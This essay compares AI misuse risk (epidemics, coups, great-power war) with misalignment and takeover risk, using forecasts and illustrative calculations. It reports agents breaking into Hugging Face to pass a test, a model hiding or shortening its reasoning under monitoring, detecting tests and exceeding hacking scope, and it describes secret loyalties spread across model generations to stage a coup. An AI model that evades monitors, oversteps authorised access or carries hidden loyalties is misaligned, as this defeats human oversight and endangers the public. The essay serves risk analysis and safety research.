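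A biological attack requires physical work, which gives defenders more places to stop it than they have against a software attack. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking access to dangerous supplies, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Much of this could be done quickly and at modest cost, yet governments haven't done it. An MIT study cited by Amodei found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus. No American federal law requires suppliers to screen orders.

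So for biology the 24 months in the example could easily be too short, and politics may matter as much as science. Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame the slow progress on how many people have to act together. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and local organisations have to change how they work, whereas the president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

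The philosophical case against expecting the period of high misuse risk to end comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has been lucky never to draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

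His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for more than a decade.

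The world narrowly avoided a worse outcome with nuclear weapons because they require materials that are hard to produce, so only a few states have built them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would probably have failed because somebody would have rediscovered the secret, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. He notes that a vulnerability can end if protection becomes affordable, but if no protection is possible and people don't lose the technology, the world is permanently vulnerable.

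The hypothesis is most threatening when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be punished. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them could try and a defence stopped 99%, about 80 would still succeed. That would be a tolerable end to the period of high misuse risk if each attack disabled one company's network, but not if any one of them could start a pandemic that kills billions.

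Reducing the number of such people wouldn't help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would need one willing person to devastate the world or thousands. His general solution is effective global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones, which he estimates would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system could end the period of high risk from lone attackers, but not from the rulers who control it.

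Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument does show that there is no guarantee of a defence for every ability. The history of computer security can't provide that guarantee, because none of the attacks in it could have ended civilisation.

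### AI on the defenders' side

The strongest reason to expect the period of high risk to end anyway is that AI also improves defence, and defenders usually get the best models first. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *A year to fix security*, by the developer jyn, describes how two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, have used this lead to help companies, governments and charities fix flaws before open-weight models could find them. If AI halved the time needed to build a defence and changed nothing else, the average number of open windows in the example would fall from 1.7 to 0.7.

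But AI progress would also bring new dangerous abilities sooner. If the time to build a defence, the lag and the time between new abilities all halve, the average number of open windows is still 1.7 (last row of the table). AI can end the period of high misuse risk only if it speeds up defence more than everything else. That seems plausible for finding and fixing flaws in software, where AI can do most of the work, but much less likely for vaccinating a population or replacing a hospital's computers, where most of the delay comes from people and physical work. Toner likewise treats the use of frontier models against weaker ones as just one part of preparation.

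Bostrom would like protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against, or as soon after as possible. He thinks delaying the dangerous ones even slightly is worthwhile, but says this won't solve the problem where destruction still has the advantage once both kinds of technology are fully developed. Biology may be such a case. Amodei's hope that technology will shift the balance toward defense is reasonable but unproven.

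### Evidence that would tell them apart

A long period without a catastrophic attack would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without an attack is 90%, and at 5% it is still 60%. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1.

Searching the same software repeatedly with better models would be more informative. If defenders are exhausting the supply of flaws, each new model should find fewer serious ones in Firefox for the same effort. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, and after a better model arrived two months later, the number of fixes rose into the hundreds. But Mozilla also searched much harder and more skilfully, so this is only weak evidence against exhaustion. Researchers could also track how long ordinary users and hospitals remain open to attack after a fix exists, since that time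 could stay the same even if Mozilla gained a decisive advantage over attackers.

For biology, researchers could repeat the MIT test of suppliers every year and see whether the result falls below 36 out of 38. Natural outbreaks are a harsher test, showing how long protection takes to arrive after the first cases. If that time fell from months to weeks for a disease nobody had prepared for, Amodei's asymmetry would be shrinking. If AI produced candidate vaccines within days but people still waited a year to get them, that would show that faster science alone doesn't end the period of high misuse risk.

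Bostrom could still be right however many periods of high misuse risk end, because the next dangerous ability might have no defence. A single ability that many people could use to kill millions, and that experts had failed for years to defend against, would be strong evidence for his view. Mirror life, hypothetical organisms that might crowd out all other life, could be an early test. Researchers can study possible protections against it before anyone is able to make it, which gives them more time than any lag before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

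## Misuse by states and small ruling groups

Most arguments for expecting catastrophic misuse early are about terrorists and criminals, who lack skills that a model can supply. A president, a general or the head of an AI company can already hire experts. The main obstacle to such a person ruling without limits is that other people may refuse to help, and a model that explains laboratory work doesn't remove that obstacle. AI that could do the work of an army and a civil service would remove it, but that AI would have to be far more capable. Defenses such as vaccines, software updates and counterterrorism policing don't protect people from their own government.

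In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says we should worry about people using AI to seize or wield power, "likely substantially more so" than about small groups using it to cause destruction. Power seizure here means a person or small group using AI to gain illegitimate control of a state or the world.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to use such systems to stage a coup, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

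The simplest way AI could help is by replacing people who might refuse. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, each of whom has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

If AI systems replace half of these people, the chance is still only 0.7%. If they replace 900, it is about 37%, and if they replace 990, about 90%. These numbers are not reliable estimates, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do and plotters choose people they trust. But they show why this danger could stay small for a long time and then grow quickly once AI can do nearly all the jobs involved.

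A plotter who replaces soldiers with AI also needs the AI to obey him, since a drone army that treated court orders as binding would obstruct him just as soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could push for military AI that puts his commands above the law, and that competition between armed forces could rush it into use. Once in power, he could use AI to replace striking workers and even the supporters who had helped him.

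A few people might also have the strongest models to themselves. Only a handful of organisations develop frontier AI, and rising costs or a government takeover of the industry could reduce the number further. If AI systems become better than people at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead, and its leaders could keep the best models for themselves, citing security. They could then develop weapons without employees who might alert the public, or hack robots and drones the armed forces already use. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

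Secret loyalties could give one person control of systems that everyone else trusts. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty might spread:

1. The head of an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and no other human knows.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successors.
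4. The armed forces start using these systems. Their testers find nothing, because the company's AI is far ahead of anything the testers have.
5. The systems stage a coup on his orders.

Cruder secret loyalties are already possible, but the whole chain requires much more. The systems have to do the research, keep the secret through military testing and pass on the loyalty accurately. If they made a mistake in passing it on, the company might end up with systems loyal to nobody.

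All of this becomes more dangerous as AI gets more capable, and it all requires AI that does what the plotter wants. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen traditional coups and the gradual dismantling of democracy, by helping with propaganda and political strategy and by finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. Less advanced models could presumably do some of this earlier, but the plotter would still need many human accomplices.

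### Governments that already rule by force

An existing dictatorship could misuse AI without needing a coup. Amodei points out that autocracies are restrained by their need for people to carry out orders, since there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. He lists four uses of AI that could remove or get around this restraint: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice. In the case of surveillance, it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have sorted through that much material before, but AI could transcribe it all and work out who was disloyal.

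Amodei notes that China has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. State misuse therefore comes early if it includes any serious abuse, but late if it includes only abuse that frees a ruler from needing people.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. Democracies come second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that keep its armed forces from acting against its own citizens. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI companies to the East India Company, which took on some functions of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

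### War between great powers

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin (2024) judges war to be the biggest threat from misuse. New technologies have often done their worst damage in wars. Past wars also give some idea of how likely another large one is, but there is no precedent for a totalitarian state that rules the whole world.

AI could speed up weapons development, lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and undermine nuclear deterrence. The race to build AGI could also cause a war by making countries think they will either win or lose everything. In one of Martin's stories, a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan and AGI leads to a war more destructive than a nuclear one. Both countries might fear falling behind, since Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like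 medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Some forms of this risk are closer than others. Cyberattacks are a near-term danger, but states have shown little interest in biological weapons because such weapons are of limited use in battle. Martin puts drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research more than five years away, partly because armed forces are slow to buy new equipment. The fear of losing the race to AGI will presumably grow as AGI gets closer.

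A war that involves AI can also result from a mistake rather than misuse. In another of Martin's stories, a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions and sets off a false alarm, and NATO attacks first. The malfunction is a mistake, even if the war kills billions, because nobody used the system to cause harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that automated command could make some military decisions more careful but also increase the danger that a conflict escalates too fast.

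Martin treats misuse as the main danger under two assumptions. The first is that AI advances gradually enough, over years, for the people using it to remain the main actors. The second is that AI systems are aligned enough, or limited enough in autonomy, that misalignment doesn't overshadow misuse. He saw early signs that both assumptions were right, since the systems of the time showed little agency or tendency to seek power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed much more agency, though they were trying to get a test score rather than power.

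### As bad as a takeover?

A great-power war could kill far more people than a terrorist attack, but the survivors could probably rebuild and govern themselves. A coup in one country would leave the rest of the world free. So neither is as bad as a permanent AI takeover unless it leads to something worse, as a coup might. Davidson and colleagues think the best strategy for taking over the world could be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

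It is unclear whether such rule would last. A ruler who no longer needed supporters couldn't be brought down by losing them. But Martin doubts that anyone could impose complete uniformity on so many cultures and competing powers. He thinks that if someone did, the result could, in the most extreme cases, be worse than human extinction.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, tentatively argues that a person would make a worse ruler than an AI. People who seize power are likely to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI system. Developers also reward models for being kind and honest much more consistently than evolution or society rewarded people. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the system accept human control, but training might still have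 given it some decent values.

Davidson also gives the main reason to doubt this. Future models may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success and not kindness, and could then do something with the world that has almost no value to people. The Hugging Face attack fits that worry better than it fits his conclusion, because many of the agents knowingly did wrong to pass a test. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Nobody has evidence that could settle the question, but it still seems unreasonable to assume that permanent rule by one person would be a small harm compared with permanent rule by AI.

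### Two misuse curves

If so, a single figure for misuse risk combines at least two risks that could change very differently over time. The risk from small attackers may rise early and then fall as defences improve, while the risk of power seizure may start low and keep rising with AI capability, as takeover risk does. The risk of war probably follows a mix of the two patterns.

We can show the effect by adding a yearly risk of power seizure to the earlier example, which uses invented numbers. This risk starts at 0.02% and, like takeover risk, doubles every year.

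| Year | Small-group misuse | Power seizure | All misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.52% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.16% | 2.16% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.64% | 2.04% | 0.32% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2.56% | 3.36% | 1.28% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 10.24% | 10.74% | 5.12% |

The risk of takeover still passes the risk of small-group misuse in year 7, but it never passes the total risk of misuse. That total barely changes from year 3 to year 5, even though the risk from terrorists falls and the risk from rulers quadruples.

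Whether there is a crossover at all may depend more on obedience than on capability. Suppose C is the probability that AI systems in a given year are capable enough to take control of a state, and m is the probability that such systems are misaligned. Then

power seizure risk = C × (1 − m) × s

takeover risk = C × m × t

where s is the chance that someone in charge of obedient systems tries to seize power and succeeds, and t is the chance that misaligned systems do. C appears in both, so greater capability alone doesn't change which risk is larger. If s is 10% and t is 50%, takeover is the larger risk only when m is above about 17%. With m at 30%, takeover is about twice as likely as power seizure. If better alignment work cuts m to 5%, it is only about a quarter as likely.

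This calculation leaves out two possibilities. Misalignment may become more likely as systems get more capable, as Redwood Research expects, and that could still cause a crossover. A system might also be neither misaligned nor willing to help with a coup, which would reduce both risks.

The two misuse curves can also affect each other. In a story Martin calls "Freedom in Security", repeated terrorist attacks using AI lead democracies to set up temporary surveillance, which then becomes permanent.

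### Checks, rivals and unreliable accomplices

Democracies have many ways to resist a seizure of power, which is one reason to expect it to remain unlikely. Martin scores his surveillance story at 3 out of 10 for plausibility, citing interest groups, courts and public opinion. He gives the same score to a story in which a coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology around the world. The scores are first impressions, not estimates of probability, but free countries have survived many crises without becoming dictatorships.

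But most of these checks rely on people whose cooperation the government needs, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a coup. As AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the ways people control their institutions, including voting and consumer choice. So a country's record of surviving past crises is weaker evidence about a future in which its army and civil service are mostly automated.

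New checks could replace the old ones. Amodei wants courts and legislators, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect a determined leader to try to remove such safeguards, but think no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight of AI companies. Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter suggests never creating a version without such refusals, even for internal use. A difficulty raised in the same discussion is that as a model gets better at resisting misuse in the real world, it matters more whether its values are right.

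Rivalry between states could prevent any one of them from ruling the world. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to prevent it, since powerful AI might find ways to strike nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A state might also use surveillance and propaganda to take control of another country without ever seeming to justify a nuclear response. He concludes that only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI, and that a country in the lead might be impossible to catch if its AI builds better AI.

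Even a stable balance of power would protect countries only from each other. Amodei fears a world of several autocratic blocs, each too strong for the others to defeat or for its own people to overthrow. Rivalry also gives governments a reason to rush military AI into service and to attack before a rival gets too far ahead. Rivalry therefore makes a world dictatorship less likely, but probably makes war and dictatorship at home more likely.

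The strongest defense of the claimed order is that a coup with AI would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over. Someone in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily have humans oversee them, because most humans would oppose the plot. If m is high, many attempted coups would end as AI takeovers, and some of the risk on the power-seizure curve should be counted as misalignment risk.

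Another participant argues the opposite, that a successful coup could make AI takeover less likely by ending the race between AI developers. If rule by the coup's leaders lost a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover lost all of it, anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% might prefer the coup. The counterargument is that AI systems that hand power to a plotter are probably well aligned, so the risk of AI takeover was probably low anyway. On that view, a successful coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over.

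That inference isn't safe either, because misaligned systems might hand power to the new ruler only temporarily. They could leave him in office while he was useful, for example because foreign governments would still negotiate with him. He would believe he was in charge, and outsiders would count the event as misuse. Classifying it as a power seizure rather than a takeover would then be little help in predicting who would eventually control the country.

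## When misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk

Whether misalignment becomes a more probable danger than misuse depends largely on how fast the risk of misalignment grows. Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect this risk to grow as AI systems become more capable: they are more likely to be misaligned, people give them more freedom to act, and they get better at gaining power.

### Why misalignment risk should rise

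Redwood is mainly concerned with what it calls egregious misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Developers who notice such a tendency can try to train it out, and they are more likely to notice it if the system has to write its plans down. Redwood expects more capable systems to do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. It also expects more of their ability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for the outcome of many steps of work. Redwood thinks this kind of training makes misalignment more likely.

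There was a little evidence for this before today's agents existed. Hadshar describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents goals that differed from what the researchers wanted. The more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. In other early experiments, larger language models were more likely to flatter users and express a desire for power. But expressing a desire for power is very different from seeking it, and in 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came closer, because they took access they knew they weren't allowed to have, though they did so for a test score.

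The second reason is that better AI systems will be more profitable to run without supervision, in huge numbers and with access to more things. When Redwood wrote its article, companies mostly kept AI out of high-stakes work and had people check its output, largely because the systems weren't good enough to trust with more.

Companies can also reduce the freedom they give AI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable models that autumn only after cutting off their internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation. But less than two months later it released a successor for complex professional projects, such as building financial models. So bad incidents can slow the growth in what people delegate to AI, but so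 far they haven't reversed that growth for long.

The third and least controversial reason is that as a model improves, it becomes better able to move from sabotage to escape to takeover, whatever its goals are.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Most evidence from 2026 bears on the first reason. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers check it, usually with another model, to catch bad intentions early. This works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning and doesn't disguise it.

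In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request. The company found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its chain of thought will have trouble hiding a plan in it. By September the result no longer held. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the share of cases in which each model followed an instruction to change its reasoning, for chains of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

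| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less when testers told it they were monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating.

OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary text, and infers that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Taking over the world presumably needs a lot of reasoning, so a model that has to write out any long plan would still be fairly easy to catch. Catching it will become more difficult if models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

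OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controlling the chain of thought. Neither is a perfect measure of how well monitoring works. Models that predicted text better before any further training were better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The causes the researchers found are mostly things that developers do anyway to make models better.

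Changes in a model's design can have the same effect. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Redwood expected this kind of design to make misalignment more likely.

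The next release continued the trend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

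A model that is harder to monitor isn't necessarily worse behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It often noted the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went past them. It did this much less often when the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. Astra may therefore be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary office and coding work, which OpenAI simulated, but more dangerous in hacking, which AISI simulated.

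A model that recognises tests could also behave well only when it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are still useful for comparing models. But the tests measured whether a model respects a warning, and a model planning a takeover would have a much stronger reason to pass than these models had.

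Developers may also be able to make reasoning readable again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring for all three models tested, whose reasoning earlier training had made less readable. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to fool one. The method hasn't been shown to work on a model as capable as Astra, and a model trained this way could still also reason silently.

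This matters for the crossover because Redwood expects substantially lower risk if people can still read models' reasoning. In that case, Redwood is also less sure that misalignment would become plausible well before most of the danger arrived, because it might become plausible only once the systems were already very capable and widely used. The 2026 findings make it more likely that people won't be able to read models' reasoning, which is the more dangerous case, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

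### How large the risk could get

Redwood roughly estimated the chance of a takeover at 0.25% for AI systems that make AI research three times as fast, 5% for systems that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for systems that fully automate it. These estimates are for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. OpenAI does make an effort, for example by monitoring all of Astra's use of tools outside the company, so the figures for OpenAI should be lower.

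The estimates grow very steeply. Between the first two, the speed of research rises a little over threefold and the risk rises twentyfold. A smooth curve through both points is

risk ≈ 0.25% × (speed-up / 3)^2.5

which gives about 1.4% for systems that make research six times as fast. This curve is only a convenient way of filling the gap between two guesses, but it shows what Redwood's view implies about timing. If it is right, most of the danger comes in a fairly short stretch of AI progress, and a crossover would be quick once it began.

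### Whether takeover risk would peak

Misalignment risk might not rise forever. It could peak around mild superintelligence, meaning AI that is somewhat better than the best humans at nearly everything, and fall afterwards. The argument goes like this:

1. A misaligned system much weaker than this would probably fail to take over.
2. A mildly superintelligent one might succeed, and people would still be relying on methods they developed for weaker systems.
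3. People who got through this stage would have had capable AI systems helping them with alignment, monitoring and defence.
4. Much more powerful systems would therefore arrive in a better prepared world.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. If the systems that do the alignment work are themselves misaligned, they can pass their goals on to their successors, as in Cotra's story of agents that recruit newer models. The danger would then grow after mild superintelligence. Redwood's estimates can't settle whether this would happen because they stop at the point where AI systems fully automate AI research.

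If takeover risk peaks and then falls, it might exceed misuse risk only temporarily. In the invented example used earlier, takeover risk doubles every year and passes misuse risk in year 7, when the two are 1.28% and 0.8%. If takeover risk then halved every year, it would still be ahead in year 8, at 0.64% compared with 0.5%, but would fall behind in year 9. If it had peaked a year sooner, it would never have been ahead in yearly risk. Takeover would stay ahead in expected deaths until year 18, though, because it kills so many more people. Expecting a peak is therefore a good reason to doubt that misalignment will be the more probable danger for long, but not much reason to worry about it less.

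### Forecasts of epidemics

For misuse, the most useful estimates concern epidemics. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what the median expert said:

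| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against bypassing models' safeguards and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk had already risen fivefold.

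There is reason not to take the experts' estimates literally. Their median is higher for a good score on an exam than for half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus, though the second would surely be much more dangerous. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the experts weren't distinguishing very finely between alarming abilities.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, later surveyed 77 people in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before they knew the trial's results, their median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although AI had met the condition attached to the earlier 1.5% forecast months before. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage.

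The forecasters had expected AI to help a lot. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without, the forecasters would put the risk at 0.7%. Success in the laboratory would be five times as high but the risk only a little over twice as high, presumably because a terrorist needs much more than laboratory skill.

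These forecasts don't measure the risk from misuse alone. Parry and colleagues count accidental leaks from laboratories as human-caused, so accidents could account for much of the 0.2%. But the forecasts cover only epidemics, and including other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, wars and coups, would raise the figure.

### Comparing probabilities and deaths

The two sets of estimates have different units. The epidemic forecasts are for a single year, and the risk recurs every year. Redwood's figures are for systems of a given ability and don't specify a period. If systems that speed up research tenfold are the best in the world for only six months, the whole 5% risk falls within those six months.

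The simplest way to compare the risks is to assume that each level of ability lasts one year. At a threefold speed-up, Redwood's 0.25% is then slightly below the unconditional 0.3% for an epidemic and well below the 1.5%. At a tenfold speed-up, Redwood's 5% is more than three times the 1.5%. Misalignment would become the more probable danger at a speed-up of little more than threefold if the epidemic figure is 0.3%, or about sixfold if it is 1.5%.

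Misuse risk accumulates over the years. At 1.5% a year, the total reaches about 7% after five years, which is more than Redwood's 5%, and it would take 19 years to match the 25% for full automation. So if AI systems take a decade to go from helping with weapons to automating research, misuse could be the more probable source of a catastrophe over the whole period, even though misalignment is the larger risk by the end.

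Comparing expected deaths requires a guess at how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti uses 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The table applies this estimate to the epidemic forecasts and counts a takeover as 8 billion deaths.

| Danger | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, no condition | 0.3% a year | 7,500 a year |
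| Epidemic, AI matches the virologists | 1.5% a year | 37,500 a year |
| Takeover, research three times as fast | 0.25% in all | 20 million in all |
| Takeover, ten times as fast | 5% in all | 400 million in all |
| Takeover, research fully automated | 25% in all | 2 billion in all |

Counting a takeover as the death of everyone may overstate the harm, since a system in control might keep people alive. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption. At a threefold speed-up, misalignment would match one year of the higher epidemic risk if a takeover were as bad as 15 million deaths, and ten years of it if a takeover were as bad as 150 million.

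Righetti's own calculation gives somewhat lower numbers for epidemics. He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers now, and 14,000 if AI systems could coach them through the laboratory work and planning. His reviewers' median for the second figure was 8,000. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, his estimate is 50,000, and the top of his range is close to a million, which is a twentieth of Redwood's lowest figure converted into deaths.

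A sceptic can fairly object that this comparison favours whichever risk has the worst imagined outcome. If the probability of takeover at a threefold speed-up were 0.00025%, a thousand times lower than Redwood thinks, the expected deaths would be 20,000, and misuse at 1.5% a year would be the larger risk. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule that out. The epidemic forecasts have at least some connection to past attacks and a laboratory trial, but there has been no takeover against which to check Redwood's guesses.

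A single panel of experts has compared misuse and misalignment risk over the same period. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its 272 participants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
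| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Misuse is slightly ahead in both columns, and the uncertainty around the 21% runs from about 15% to 27.5%. The panel's highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI having dangerous capabilities, a category that covers harm by both people and misaligned systems. These experts don't seem to expect a long period in which misuse is a serious danger and misalignment is not. They may be poor judges of the absolute level, since the panel put all 24 risks in the survey, including environmental harm, at 5% or more even with safeguards. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may think it more likely than others do.

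### Attaching dates

None of these estimates gives a date for the crossover. The Delphi panel (a Delphi study lets experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers) gave one probability for the whole five years, so its results can't show which risk is larger in a given year. Redwood ties its figures to AI capabilities and says only that risk could rise quickly over time if capabilities do. The epidemic forecasts are for 2028.

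One can get rough dates by estimating when AI will speed up research by the amounts in Redwood's estimates. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic in October 2026. Redwood defines speed-up differently, so this is only an approximate starting point. The table shows when the speed-up would reach larger factors under two assumed rates, doubling every year and doubling every two years.

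| Speed-up | Risk on Redwood's curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.25% | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 6 times | 1.4% | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 10 times | 5% | February 2029 | June 2031 |

If misuse risk is 1.5% a year, misalignment would become the larger yearly risk around 2028 on the fast path and around the start of 2030 on the slow one. At 0.3%, the dates would be about June 2027 and early 2028. Using either end of METR's range for the speed-up (1.3 to 3 times) instead of 2 shifts the fast dates by about seven months. If the speed-up is 3 times, Anthropic had already reached the first row in October 2026.

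These dates agree fairly well with the projection from time horizons, which suggests that sometime between July 2028 and April 2030, AI agents could do tasks that take a person a working year. Both calculations assume that recent trends continue, so neither independently supports the other. If AI research depends mainly on computing power, or on judgment that models can't be trained in, the speed-up could stall at three or four times and the crossover might not come for decades.

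OpenAI's thresholds offer another way to date the sequence. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber operations in February 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement, its threshold for speeding up AI research. That rating came 16 months after the one for biology and nine months after the one for cyber. This order fits the claim, though OpenAI's choice of thresholds had made it likely. The dates also suggest that the gap is months long. An unreleased model may have reached the AI research threshold earlier.

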